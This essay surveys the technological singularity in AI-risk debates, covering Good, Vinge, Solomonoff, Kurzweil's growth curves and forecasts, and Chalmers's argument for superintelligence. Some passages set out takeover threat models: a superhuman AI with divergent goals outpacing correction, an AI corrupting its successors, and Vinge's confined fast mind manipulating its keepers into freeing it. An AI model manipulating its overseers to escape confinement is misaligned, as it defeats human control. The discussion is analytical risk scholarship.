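# The technological singularity in debates about AI risk: Kurzweil, Chalmers and the hardware objections

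## What the singularity is and why arguments about AI risk refer to it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence rises far beyond the human level within a short time. Most accounts of how this could happen rely on a feedback loop called the intelligence explosion, in which people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and the process repeats. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits and the end of the human race among the possible dangers.

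Writers on AI risk refer to the singularity because people would have little chance to notice and repair a dangerous fault in machines that went from roughly human ability to overwhelming superiority in a few months or years. Some sceptics reply that computing hardware cannot improve fast enough to allow such a rapid change in the next few decades.

### History of the term

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating pace of change in technology and in how people live. The trend seemed to point to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The wording is Ulam's summary of the conversation, and it does not mention intelligent machines. In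 mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, often because its value grows without limit, so the metaphor would have come easily to both men.

The idea of a machine that improves machines has a separate origin in the work of the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1962) supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at much greater expense, and then one with that of a baby Newton for a little more money. They could educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage.

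Three years later, Good (1965) turned the thought into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers and many others omit this condition when they quote Good, but the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent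 machine before 2000.

Vinge used the word "singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence in his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, a passage of which is reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared what lay beyond that point to the centre of a black hole, which no one outside can see into. His 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, brought the idea to a wider audience. In it he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a estimate based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He allowed for four routes to it (intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the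 human brain). Vinge thought that von Neumann had had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he considered the creation of something smarter than people to be the essence of the singularity.

### Three senses of the word

Later writers gave the term "singularity" more meanings. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine and noted that even Vinge's essay uses several. Most of the confusion comes from three of the nine.

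Some people use "singularity" to mean change too fast or too strange to predict. Ulam's remark and Vinge's comparison to a black hole both fit this meaning. The claim is about human foresight. The strongest version is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as clever, just as nobody can foresee every move of a chess computer without playing at its level.

Others mean Good's self-feeding process, a mechanism that could operate even if its results were fairly predictable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), arguing that it runs away if each improvement in intelligence leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Chalmers treats Good's mechanism as the core of the concept. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers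 (2012) defined a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. Arguments about AI risk nearly always depend on this sense.

In the remaining, mathematical sense, speed or intelligence goes to infinity at a definite date. Sandberg found few people, if any, who considered a real infinity plausible, and complained that the name had led critics to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Some researchers use equations whose solutions go to infinity, but they expect the equations to fail before that date. Such a model can still be useful if it describes the growth well over a large range before it fails.

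Mixing the senses of "singularity" produces bad arguments. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, forecasts dates by extending smooth curves of technical progress. Yudkowsky pointed out that extending today's curve for computer power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, to predict what 2099 will be like, contradicts the strong forms of the other two schools. One holds that superhuman minds are unpredictable, which would make the forecast worthless. The other holds that they would speed up research, so the old curve would no longer apply.

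### Intelligence explosion and speed explosion

Good's argument involves machines that get better at thinking, but the argument for a speed explosion needs only machines that think faster. If the designers of computers are themselves programs, a faster computer makes them work faster, so they produce the next faster computer sooner. Chalmers credits this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who made it in 1985, and takes its simplest version from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky.

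That version starts from the observation that computing speed doubles about every two years. Suppose each doubling takes two years of work by designers, and suppose the designers are now AI systems of human ability running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so they get through their next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three, and so on:

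2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings fit within four years. The arithmetic is sound, but the story must fail because the later doublings leave too little time to make the hardware. The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half and the twentieth about two minutes. In those two minutes someone would have to design a new chip, manufacture it and move the designers onto it, and fast thinking does not by itself speed up a chip factory.

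Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, did not use this series. His model was slower and included the cost of the machines. The price of computing was then halving about every four years, and he assumed that the pace depended on the number of computer scientists. Once an artificial research community matched the human one in size, the halving time would fall from four years to two. Two equations describe the loop:

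dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here *c* is the size of the research community, part human and part artificial, and *x* is price-performance, the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys. Both equal 1 at the start. *R* is spending on machine researchers, and *A* is a constant set so that *x* doubles every four years as long as *c* stays at 1. As computing gets cheaper, the same spending buys more machine researchers, whose work makes computing cheaper still.

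For any positive level of spending, *c* reaches infinity at a finite date. This takes about four and a half years if a year's spending at starting prices would buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that spending, and about 21 and a half with a hundredth.

Solomonoff's own scenario used the figure of 11 years. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion dollars. He expected that total to fall to 100 million dollars over the next forty years, after which spending ten million dollars a year would set off the growth. He did not believe that the growth would become infinite. He wrote that infinities of this kind usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he doubted the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper.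 It had done so until then only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He suggested that the shock to society would be like receiving relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear bombs and computers in a single year.

The two explosions are logically independent, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. He called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strongly superhuman" for one that differs in quality. Chalmers observes that the two processes work well together. If each machine were twice as fast as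 its designer and 10% more intelligent, and this could continue without end, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four years. He acknowledges that the laws of physics forbid this, and claims only that the process might continue up to the physical limits and that human brains are probably nowhere near them.

In a 1996 exchange on an internet mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson objected that becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings take longer over each step. Yudkowsky (1996) answered that increasing speed alone would be enough to complete any task, however hard, provided that computer power doubled with every two years of the machines' own working time. This assumes that better chips never become harder to design, so Hanson's objection applies to chip design too. According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky later marked his 1996 article as obsolete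 and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends. Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder remains the main question in the mathematics of runaway growth.

### Levels of AI and measures of computing

Many philosophers use Chalmers's terms for the stages of the process. Human-level AI, which he writes as "AI", is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence, or AI++, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In his argument, he measures intelligence by what a system does, so a machine could reach any of these levels without being conscious.

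Recursive self-improvement is a broader term than intelligence explosion. Ord applies it whenever AI does some of the work of building its successor, even if people still do nearly all of that work or the gains soon stop. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which the gains escalate.

Disputes about hardware concern compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. FLOP counts the total amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine does it. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ (a one followed by fifteen zeros) FLOP/s would do about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days. One thousand of the same chips would need a thousand days to do the same work. A developer short of chips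 can therefore often finish a given calculation by waiting, but an intelligence explosion that depends on ever shorter cycles does not leave time to wait.

### The risk argument

The common argument that connects the singularity with danger has four links:

1. AI reaches the human level.
2. It soon becomes far more capable than people.
3. Its goals differ from theirs.
4. People have no time to correct it before it does irreversible harm.

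The singularity provides the rapid rise in link 2. Human researchers might bring AI to the human level by ordinary work, without a feedback loop. The intelligence explosion is the usual reason for expecting the next stage to take years or less instead of generations.

The argument for an intelligence explosion gives no reason to expect that the resulting systems would have bad goals. That claim needs its own support. The legal philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), calls it the Unfriendliness Thesis and distinguishes it from the Explosion Thesis. He says the main argument for it is that the range of possible minds is vast and most of them would have values opposed to human ones. Danaher objects that this treats every possible mind as equally probable, so the thesis needs further arguments. One is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently,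 so a very capable system might pursue almost anything. Danaher also describes the opposite view, that more intelligent minds are more likely to hold true moral beliefs and to act on them. Someone who holds that view can expect an intelligence explosion and welcome it.

People would have little time to correct a faulty system, partly because AI capabilities would rise so quickly. Ord gives several reasons why recursive self-improvement could be extremely dangerous. It would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between successive models would remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A single AI with the wrong goals might also deliberately corrupt all of its successors.

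Vinge had already argued that locking such a machine up would fail. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoners' time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. Much of the example's force comes from the factor of a million, since prisoners who thought only ten times faster than their masters would have a smaller advantage, and the masters would have longer to react.

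Hardware sceptics hold that physical or economic limits of computing rule out an early intelligence explosion, so they dispute the claim that AI's intelligence will rise rapidly. If they are right, people gain time, and the last step of the argument becomes weaker too. Their objection does not settle whether AI will reach the human level or what goals it will have. Danaher thought many of the bad consequences would follow from AI+ even without an explosion, though perhaps in a milder form.

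## Kurzweil's case: technology that speeds its own progress

Ray Kurzweil's argument starts with the history of technology and of life before it, whereas I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a machine that can design machines. Kurzweil holds that technical progress has been speeding up all along, because people use each generation of tools to build the next, and that self-improving AI will carry this process further. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defined the singularity as a future period when technology will change so fast, and affect people so deeply, that it will irreversibly transform human life. He expects people to take part in the rise of machine intelligence by merging with the machines.

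### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, applied his claim to both biological and technological evolution. Evolution uses the methods from one stage to create the next, so later stages go faster. DNA let living things record designs that worked. Engineers drew the first computers on paper, but later engineers used computers to design new ones and could finish a complex system in days.

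Investment adds a second feedback loop. As computing becomes cheaper, people find more uses for it, and the industry has more money to spend on research. Kurzweil contrasted the handful of computer projects of the 1940s with an industry that took in more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005.

Kurzweil calls a method such as shrinking transistors a paradigm, and he accepts that each one follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a selection of his essays, explains that a replacement is usually ready because research money moves to the alternatives as the old method matures. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still hold the vacuum, and by then transistors already had a market in portable radios. Successive S-curves, each rising as the previous one flattens,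 can add up to continuous exponential growth.

In the 2001 essay Kurzweil wrote the first loop as a pair of equations. *V* is computing power per unit of cost, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · V

Together, the two equations give dW/dt = c₁c₂ · W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises. Kurzweil calls the first equation conservative, because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. The second is harder to defend, because it assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of useful knowledge, however much engineers have already discovered.

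### Five computing technologies since 1890

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, from the era of the 1890 US census machines to the personal computers of about 2000. It shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. Kurzweil calculates that this figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century.

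The chart runs through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end no later than 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes. If Kurzweil is right, the trend began before the transistor and should outlast it. This is his answer to critics such as the economist John Quiggin, whose *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) reprints a 2005 review in which he called Moore's law the key to Kurzweil's forecasts for AI.

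So far the technology has changed less than he expected. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who extended the chart in *moores law over 125 years* (2023), found that the leading chips were first general-purpose processors, then graphics processors, then chips specialised for neural networks. All of these are silicon integrated circuits, the fifth technology, which designers found better ways to use. Nanotube circuits did not replace it.

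Other estimates also show long-run exponential growth, but at a slower rate. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found that since the 1940s the computing a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every five years when measured in instructions per second (doubling every 1.5 years), and every 7.7 years when measured in FLOP/s (doubling every 2.3 years). The charts of this trend are not all independent, because some share a source. The roboticist Hans Moravec's list of machines appears among the sources for Kurzweil's 2005 chart, in *Exponential Growth of Computing*, and Moravec also supplied much of the data for a well-known series by the economist William Nordhaus.

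A common objection is that exponential growth always meets a limit, as when rabbits reach a new habitat and multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on its own growing stock of tools and on the variety of ideas and markets around it, which have no comparable limit. He accepts that physics limits computing, but he does not expect anyone to approach that limit this century.

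Past data cannot show how far away a ceiling is. When a pure exponential would have reached a tenth of the ceiling, an S-curve is only 9% lower, a gap nobody could detect in data as rough as old computer prices. The same applies to the whole chain of technologies. By Kurzweil's count, engineers have moved to a new technology four times, which is good evidence that they look for replacements but weaker evidence that a replacement always exists.

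### A century of progress in 25 years

Kurzweil argues that most forecasters go wrong because they assume change will continue at its present pace. He gives the example of lily pads that cover just under 1% of a lake and look harmless, although seven more doublings will cover all of it. In 1990, biochemists who had needed a year to transcribe one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that 15 years would be enough for the rest, but the project finished slightly early.

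Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. The resulting totals are startling, and they depend on how the doubling happens. The table gives them in years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

| Period | Rate doubles in a step each decade | Rate rises smoothly | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th century | 20 | 14 | 20 (25 in the 2001 essay) |
| 2000 to 2025 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
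| 21st century | 20,460 | 14,800 | about 20,000 |

In the stepped version, the first decade runs at twice the rate of 2000 and yields 20 years of progress. The second runs at four times that rate and yields 40, and the next five years, at eight times the rate, yield another 40, which makes 100 in 25 years. The full century yields 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress. The smooth version is an integral, (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years, and it takes nearly 30 calendar years to produce the first 100 years of progress. Kurzweil's figures match the stepped version, which is the more generous. In both versions, the 21st century yields 1,024 times as much progress as the 20th, so his comparison between centuries is unaffected.

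In 2005 he also wrote that the next 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 calendar years and the following 20 only seven. Under his assumption of smooth doubling, successive blocks of 20 years take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 calendar years, and their sum grows without limit, so progress does not become infinite at a finite date. It would do so in 2028 if each block instead took half as long as the one before, since 14 + 7 + 3½ + … = 28. Kurzweil holds that growth rates will stay finite, though steep enough to look vertical to people who have not enhanced their brains. The book's appendix (*SingularityisNear Appendix*) includes equations that reach infinity at a finite date, such as dW/dt = W², but his dated forecasts come from a formula that stays finite.

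This arithmetic doesn't show that progress doubles every decade. There is no unit for measuring a "year of progress", so Kurzweil turns to lists of milestones. He plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. Two billion years separate the origin of life from complex cells, and 14 years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. When both axes are logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line.

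Kurzweil anticipated the objection that he chose the events himself, so he combined 15 lists from sources that include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled two of the 15, grouped the events into 28 clusters and found the same line. This answers the objection, but all the compilers live in the present and know far more about recent events than about remote ones. If a list-maker picks events that lie 1,000, 100 and 10 years back, the gaps are 900 and 90 years, and the points fall on a straight line whether or not history accelerated. A compiler who spaced events this way in 1500 would have concluded that a singularity was approaching then.

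Economic statistics offer a test that does not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. In 2001 Kurzweil forecast that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an assessment published on the 20th anniversary of his book, finds that US productivity growth slowed, from 36% between 1990 and 2004 to 18% between 2005 and 2019. Kurzweil had argued that official figures understate growth by at least one percentage point a year because they miss much of the improvement in the quality of goods. Adding a point to every year would still leave a slowdown, so his defence works only if the statistics miss more and more over time. AI might still reverse the slowdown, and *Halfway to the Singularity* predicts that it will raise productivity because it can replace human labour.

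### The forecasts for 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil made his best-known forecast in 1999. He told Science Friday that he had predicted two things by 2029: a machine that passes the Turing test, meaning judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a computer that can do anything a human can. He has not moved the date. In an interview that TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes, he mentions Elon Musk's forecast of 2026 and replies that the systems of that year will remind people of AGI but not convince them.

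Kurzweil derived his 2045 date for the singularity from his curve for computing. As *Halfway to the Singularity* explains, he calculated in 2005 that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ operations per second. The computing capacity built in a single year would then be a billion times that of all human brains combined. He did not say why a billion, rather than a million or a trillion, should mark the singularity. In his appendix, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ operations per second slightly later, around 2049.

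It is possible to check the early part of this curve. His formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys, *S*, is

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

It gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶ for 2023, close to his estimate for one human brain. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a defence of Kurzweil's curve, lists the speeds and prices of chips on sale that year. A commenter on the post supplied the speed used in the last row below.

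| Chip | Operations counted | Operations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall against the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | general arithmetic | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 210-fold |
| AMD RX 7600 | general arithmetic | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 135-fold |
| Google TPU v5e | 8-bit, estimated price | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 130-fold |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 83-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit matrix operations | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 26-fold |

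Kurzweil later gave a figure of 130 billion calculations per second per dollar for a Google machine, which also comes to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000. This supports the claim in *Halfway to the Singularity* that the forecast missed by about two orders of magnitude, although the gap is smaller for the most favourable chip. The H100 figure already counts a mode that skips zeros, and if the same mode is counted for the RTX 4090, that card falls short only 13-fold. These speeds are theoretical peaks, and most of the prices cover only a chip or card, not the rest of the computer.

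A condition in the 2001 essay makes the forecast harder to check. Kurzweil wrote that his figures from 2000 onwards count the simple calculations of neural networks, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Dividing the forecast by 100 would bring it within about a factor of two of the general-arithmetic rows. But the formula fits the conventional machines of the 20th century and continues past 2000 without a jump, and chips specialised for neural-network arithmetic still fall well short of the forecast before that division.

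The formula reaches the H100's figure of 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in 2017, so computing was about six years late in 2023, a modest delay. The delay will stay at six years only if price-performance now doubles about every 11 months, as the formula requires, but the evidence points to slower growth. In 2015, AI Impacts found that a tenfold gain was taking 10 to 16 years on recent data, compared with four years over the previous quarter-century. On a different list of machines, used by a former chip designer who commented on the 2023 defence, a hundredfold gain took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003 and 11 years from 2012. Even Kurzweil's 2024 book, as outlined in expanding.mind's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, gives a doubling time of about 16 months, longer than the one year he reported in 2001.

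One of Kurzweil's defenders argues in the 2023 post that recent slowdowns reflect the flattening of one technology, and would not bet against a curve that had held for 123 years. Another commenter points out that Nvidia's profit margins inflate the price of chips, so computing could become about ten times cheaper if competition brought prices close to manufacturing cost. This would be a one-time gain, but the formula needs the growth rate to keep rising.

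*Halfway to the Singularity* projects that $1,000 will buy at most about 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2045, a ten-millionth of Kurzweil's original forecast. Kurzweil still gives 2045 as the date, but his justification has changed. The publisher's page for his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes 2045 as the time when people will be able to multiply their intelligence a millionfold by connecting their brains to the cloud.

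Progress in AI has been much closer to his schedule than the fall in the price of computing. Developers spent vastly more than $1,000 on existing hardware instead of waiting for a machine at that price to match a brain. In 2001 Kurzweil thought the most promising route was to scan the human brain and copy its design. He also expected that computers would read and understand documents by the 2010s and could then work through all the world's literature, which is much closer to how developers later trained language models.

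Assessments of his wider record vary greatly depending on the scorer. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who calls Kurzweil his mentor, credits him with 86% accuracy in the title of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports lower scores from volunteers on the online forum LessWrong. They judged 172 of the predictions he had made in 1999 for 2009, and found 42% true and 46% false. Of 105 predictions for 2019, they found 24% true and 67% false. Many of the predictions that failed for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction but too early with the date.

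Some of Kurzweil's worst predictions concern medicine. In an essay from around 2001, he predicted that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. It has risen far more slowly. At a conference in 2003, the biologist James Watson predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil said five to ten years, based on experiments in mice, but no such drug had reached the market by 2015. Better computers do little to shorten a clinical trial. Kurzweil's method works best for quantities that engineers can improve directly, but the singularity he describes also requires great advances in medicine and in brain surgery, or a substitute for surgery.

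### Merging with the machines

Instead of surgery, Kurzweil proposes nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller, which in 2001 he expected by about 2030. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, communicate with neurons and link them to external computers. The biological part of a person's intelligence would stay fixed while the artificial part kept growing, until most of the thinking took place in the machine. Kurzweil concludes that after the singularity there will be no distinction between human and machine, and that civilisation will still be human.

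People would need enhancement to keep up with ever faster progress. Kurzweil imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent and think a million times faster, and calculates that they would make a century of progress in an hour. The speed alone accounts for this, since a million hours is about 114 years. As in Good's argument, machines speed up progress by redesigning themselves, but Kurzweil sees them as extending the old trend and expects people to be joined to them.

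Kurzweil is extremely optimistic about these technologies. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his plan to have an AI recreate his dead father from 50 boxes of papers, DNA from the grave and the memories of people who knew him. In November 2026 he was still presenting AI as a part of humanity, telling Fortune, "It did not come from Mars. We created that." He also advises a company developing links between brains and computers, according to the Fortune article, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026).

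Fortune printed his statement alongside a warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider. She argues that after enough enhancement, the person who remains may be somebody else, and that people might end their lives this way without knowing it. Kurzweil had raised the same problem for his own view in 2001. He reasoned that a perfect copy of his brain would not be him, because he could still be standing beside it. Replacing his neurons one by one would produce the same copy and leave no original, so it seems to end his life too. Yet the body replaces its own particles all the time, and nobody thinks that this kills anyone. He did not resolve the puzzle. If Schneider is right, merging with machines could leave the future to minds that descend from people without preserving the people themselves.

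### Danger and the exchange with Bill Joy

Kurzweil acknowledges that the singularity carries risks. In 2001 he warned of engineered pathogens, of nanobots that copy themselves without stopping, and of governments or extremists who might put nanobots in a water supply to monitor or control people's thoughts. He also wrote that progress would get out of human control, and that people's belief that they had a hand "on the plug" was an illusion. He still expected the good uses to outweigh the bad.

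Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, drew a different conclusion from the same dangers. In his *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", he recommended relinquishment, which meant giving up development of the most dangerous technologies. In public debates, Kurzweil usually ended up defending Joy's view that the dangers were real. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but said it would take only 25 because progress was accelerating.

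The two men disagreed about how much to give up. Kurzweil thinks that abandoning a whole field would deny treatment to sick people and drive the work underground, where the least responsible would have all the expertise. He also doubts that anyone could do it, because he expects advanced AI to come from thousands of small steps, each the next version of some company's product, and a company that refused to take its next step would go out of business. This explains why one company cannot stop alone, but it does not show that governments could not stop all of them together. Kurzweil does support narrow prohibitions. He endorsed a guideline against building devices that can replicate in the natural environment, and a design in which nanobots must fetch the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server.

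Kurzweil is reassured that defenders have mostly contained computer viruses, which also replicate. He argues that people would defend themselves more seriously against a deadlier threat. But programmers learned to stop viruses through many attacks that did limited damage, and people could not learn this way if the first failure were catastrophic.

Kurzweil's main reassurance about superhuman AI is that humans will merge with it. He expects the new intelligence to respect its biological heritage because it will grow out of human civilisation, and he thinks unenhanced people will see it as a devoted servant. He offers little argument that machines will keep the values of the people who built them. He also expects AI to reach human level by 2029, but the merger to come only in 2045. For up to 16 years, people would need some other way to control separate machines at least as capable as themselves.

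## Chalmers's argument from human-level AI to superintelligence

Kurzweil reached his dates by extrapolating trends, whereas Chalmers tried to show that superintelligence follows from a few general assumptions, even if nobody can say exactly when it will arrive. He developed the argument for a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York and published it the next year. He numbered the premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

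### The premises and their time limits

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human-level AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once it exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, superintelligence will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore superintelligence will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" means the combined length of one "before long" and two "soon after" periods. Chalmers thought "soon after" could also reasonably mean "within years", but he preferred a claim that was easier to defend.

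In 2012, Chalmers replied to the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, who had objected that the brain may be too complex to copy. Chalmers answered that simulating individual brain cells and their connections might take until the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining details of the brain's structure, and one more for the body and its surroundings. A hardware sceptic who expects no intelligence explosion in the next few decades can accept all of this, and would disagree with Chalmers's argument only if its premises were given shorter timescales.

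A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers gives the examples of a nuclear war, a loss of interest and a deliberate ban. He keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be almost empty if "defeater" meant anything that prevents a singularity. The definition rests on a general principle that someone who is able to do something, wants to do it enough, and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it.

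Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a lack of capacity. This matters for the hardware debate because machines might know how to design better successors when nobody can make enough chips to run them. In that case, his conclusion could be true even if superintelligence never arrived.

### Two arguments for human-level AI

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that people will eventually be able to emulate a brain. The brain, like every other organ, appears to be a machine made of parts that obey physical laws. An emulation would simulate the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. Since he measures intelligence by behaviour, an emulation of an ordinary person's brain would count as human-level AI.

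Several philosophers and scientists deny that a computer could do this. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, which concerns the limits of formal proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Hubert Dreyfus holds that the brain does not work by following rules. Chalmers replies that Penrose and Dreyfus both allow that the brain could be a mechanism of some kind. Engineers could then build a system with the same kind of mechanism, which would not have to be an ordinary computer.

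John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but the argument does not depend on who is right, because machines that behaved superintelligently would transform the world even if they had no minds. The remaining objection is that a nonphysical mind might act on the brain in ways nobody can copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness. He sees little evidence for this strong form of it, but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

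His other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that only intelligent beings can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if it almost never evolves elsewhere. Their existence is therefore poor evidence that the process is easy. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours. By 2012 Chalmers relied mainly on emulation and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

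Both arguments concern whether human-level AI is possible, not which method will produce it first. In 2010 Chalmers also listed machine learning and direct programming as possible methods, but doubted that direct programming would succeed. Developers have since made most of their progress with machine learning, without emulating a brain.

### From human-level AI to AI+

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people usually improve a computing product soon after they invent it. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, a modest improvement will produce AI+.

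Some methods of creating human-level intelligence, such as biological reproduction, are not extendible. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, since copying a brain more accurately would not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Emulation is Chalmers's best support for the first premise, but it does not directly support the second. He answers that emulations would help researchers find an extendible method. People could run them on faster hardware, link them in large groups, modify them, or study them to learn how thinking works. A learning algorithm is a simpler case, because researchers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

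Chalmers finds two possible objections implausible, though he cannot rule them out: that humans are already at a peak of intelligence, and that people can build minds as good as their own but no better. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that this premise needs only a small extension, just past the most intelligent human, and that he expects later systems to invent new methods.

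### The chain of generations

The step from AI+ to superintelligence is Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. A later system counts as the next member of the sequence only if the current member created it and it is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. Chalmers then reasons as follows:

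1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Each member of the sequence will create the next, absent defeaters.
3. If the sequence continues without end, it eventually reaches superintelligence.

The argument depends on how intelligence is measured. For any measure on which it works, there is probably another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Chalmers answers that only measures close to our ordinary idea of intelligence are relevant. Many small steps might also never add up to a gap as large as the one between a person and a mouse. He avoids this problem by treating δ as a ratio and defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. The number is a placeholder, since there is no agreed way to tell when one mind is 100 times as intelligent as another.

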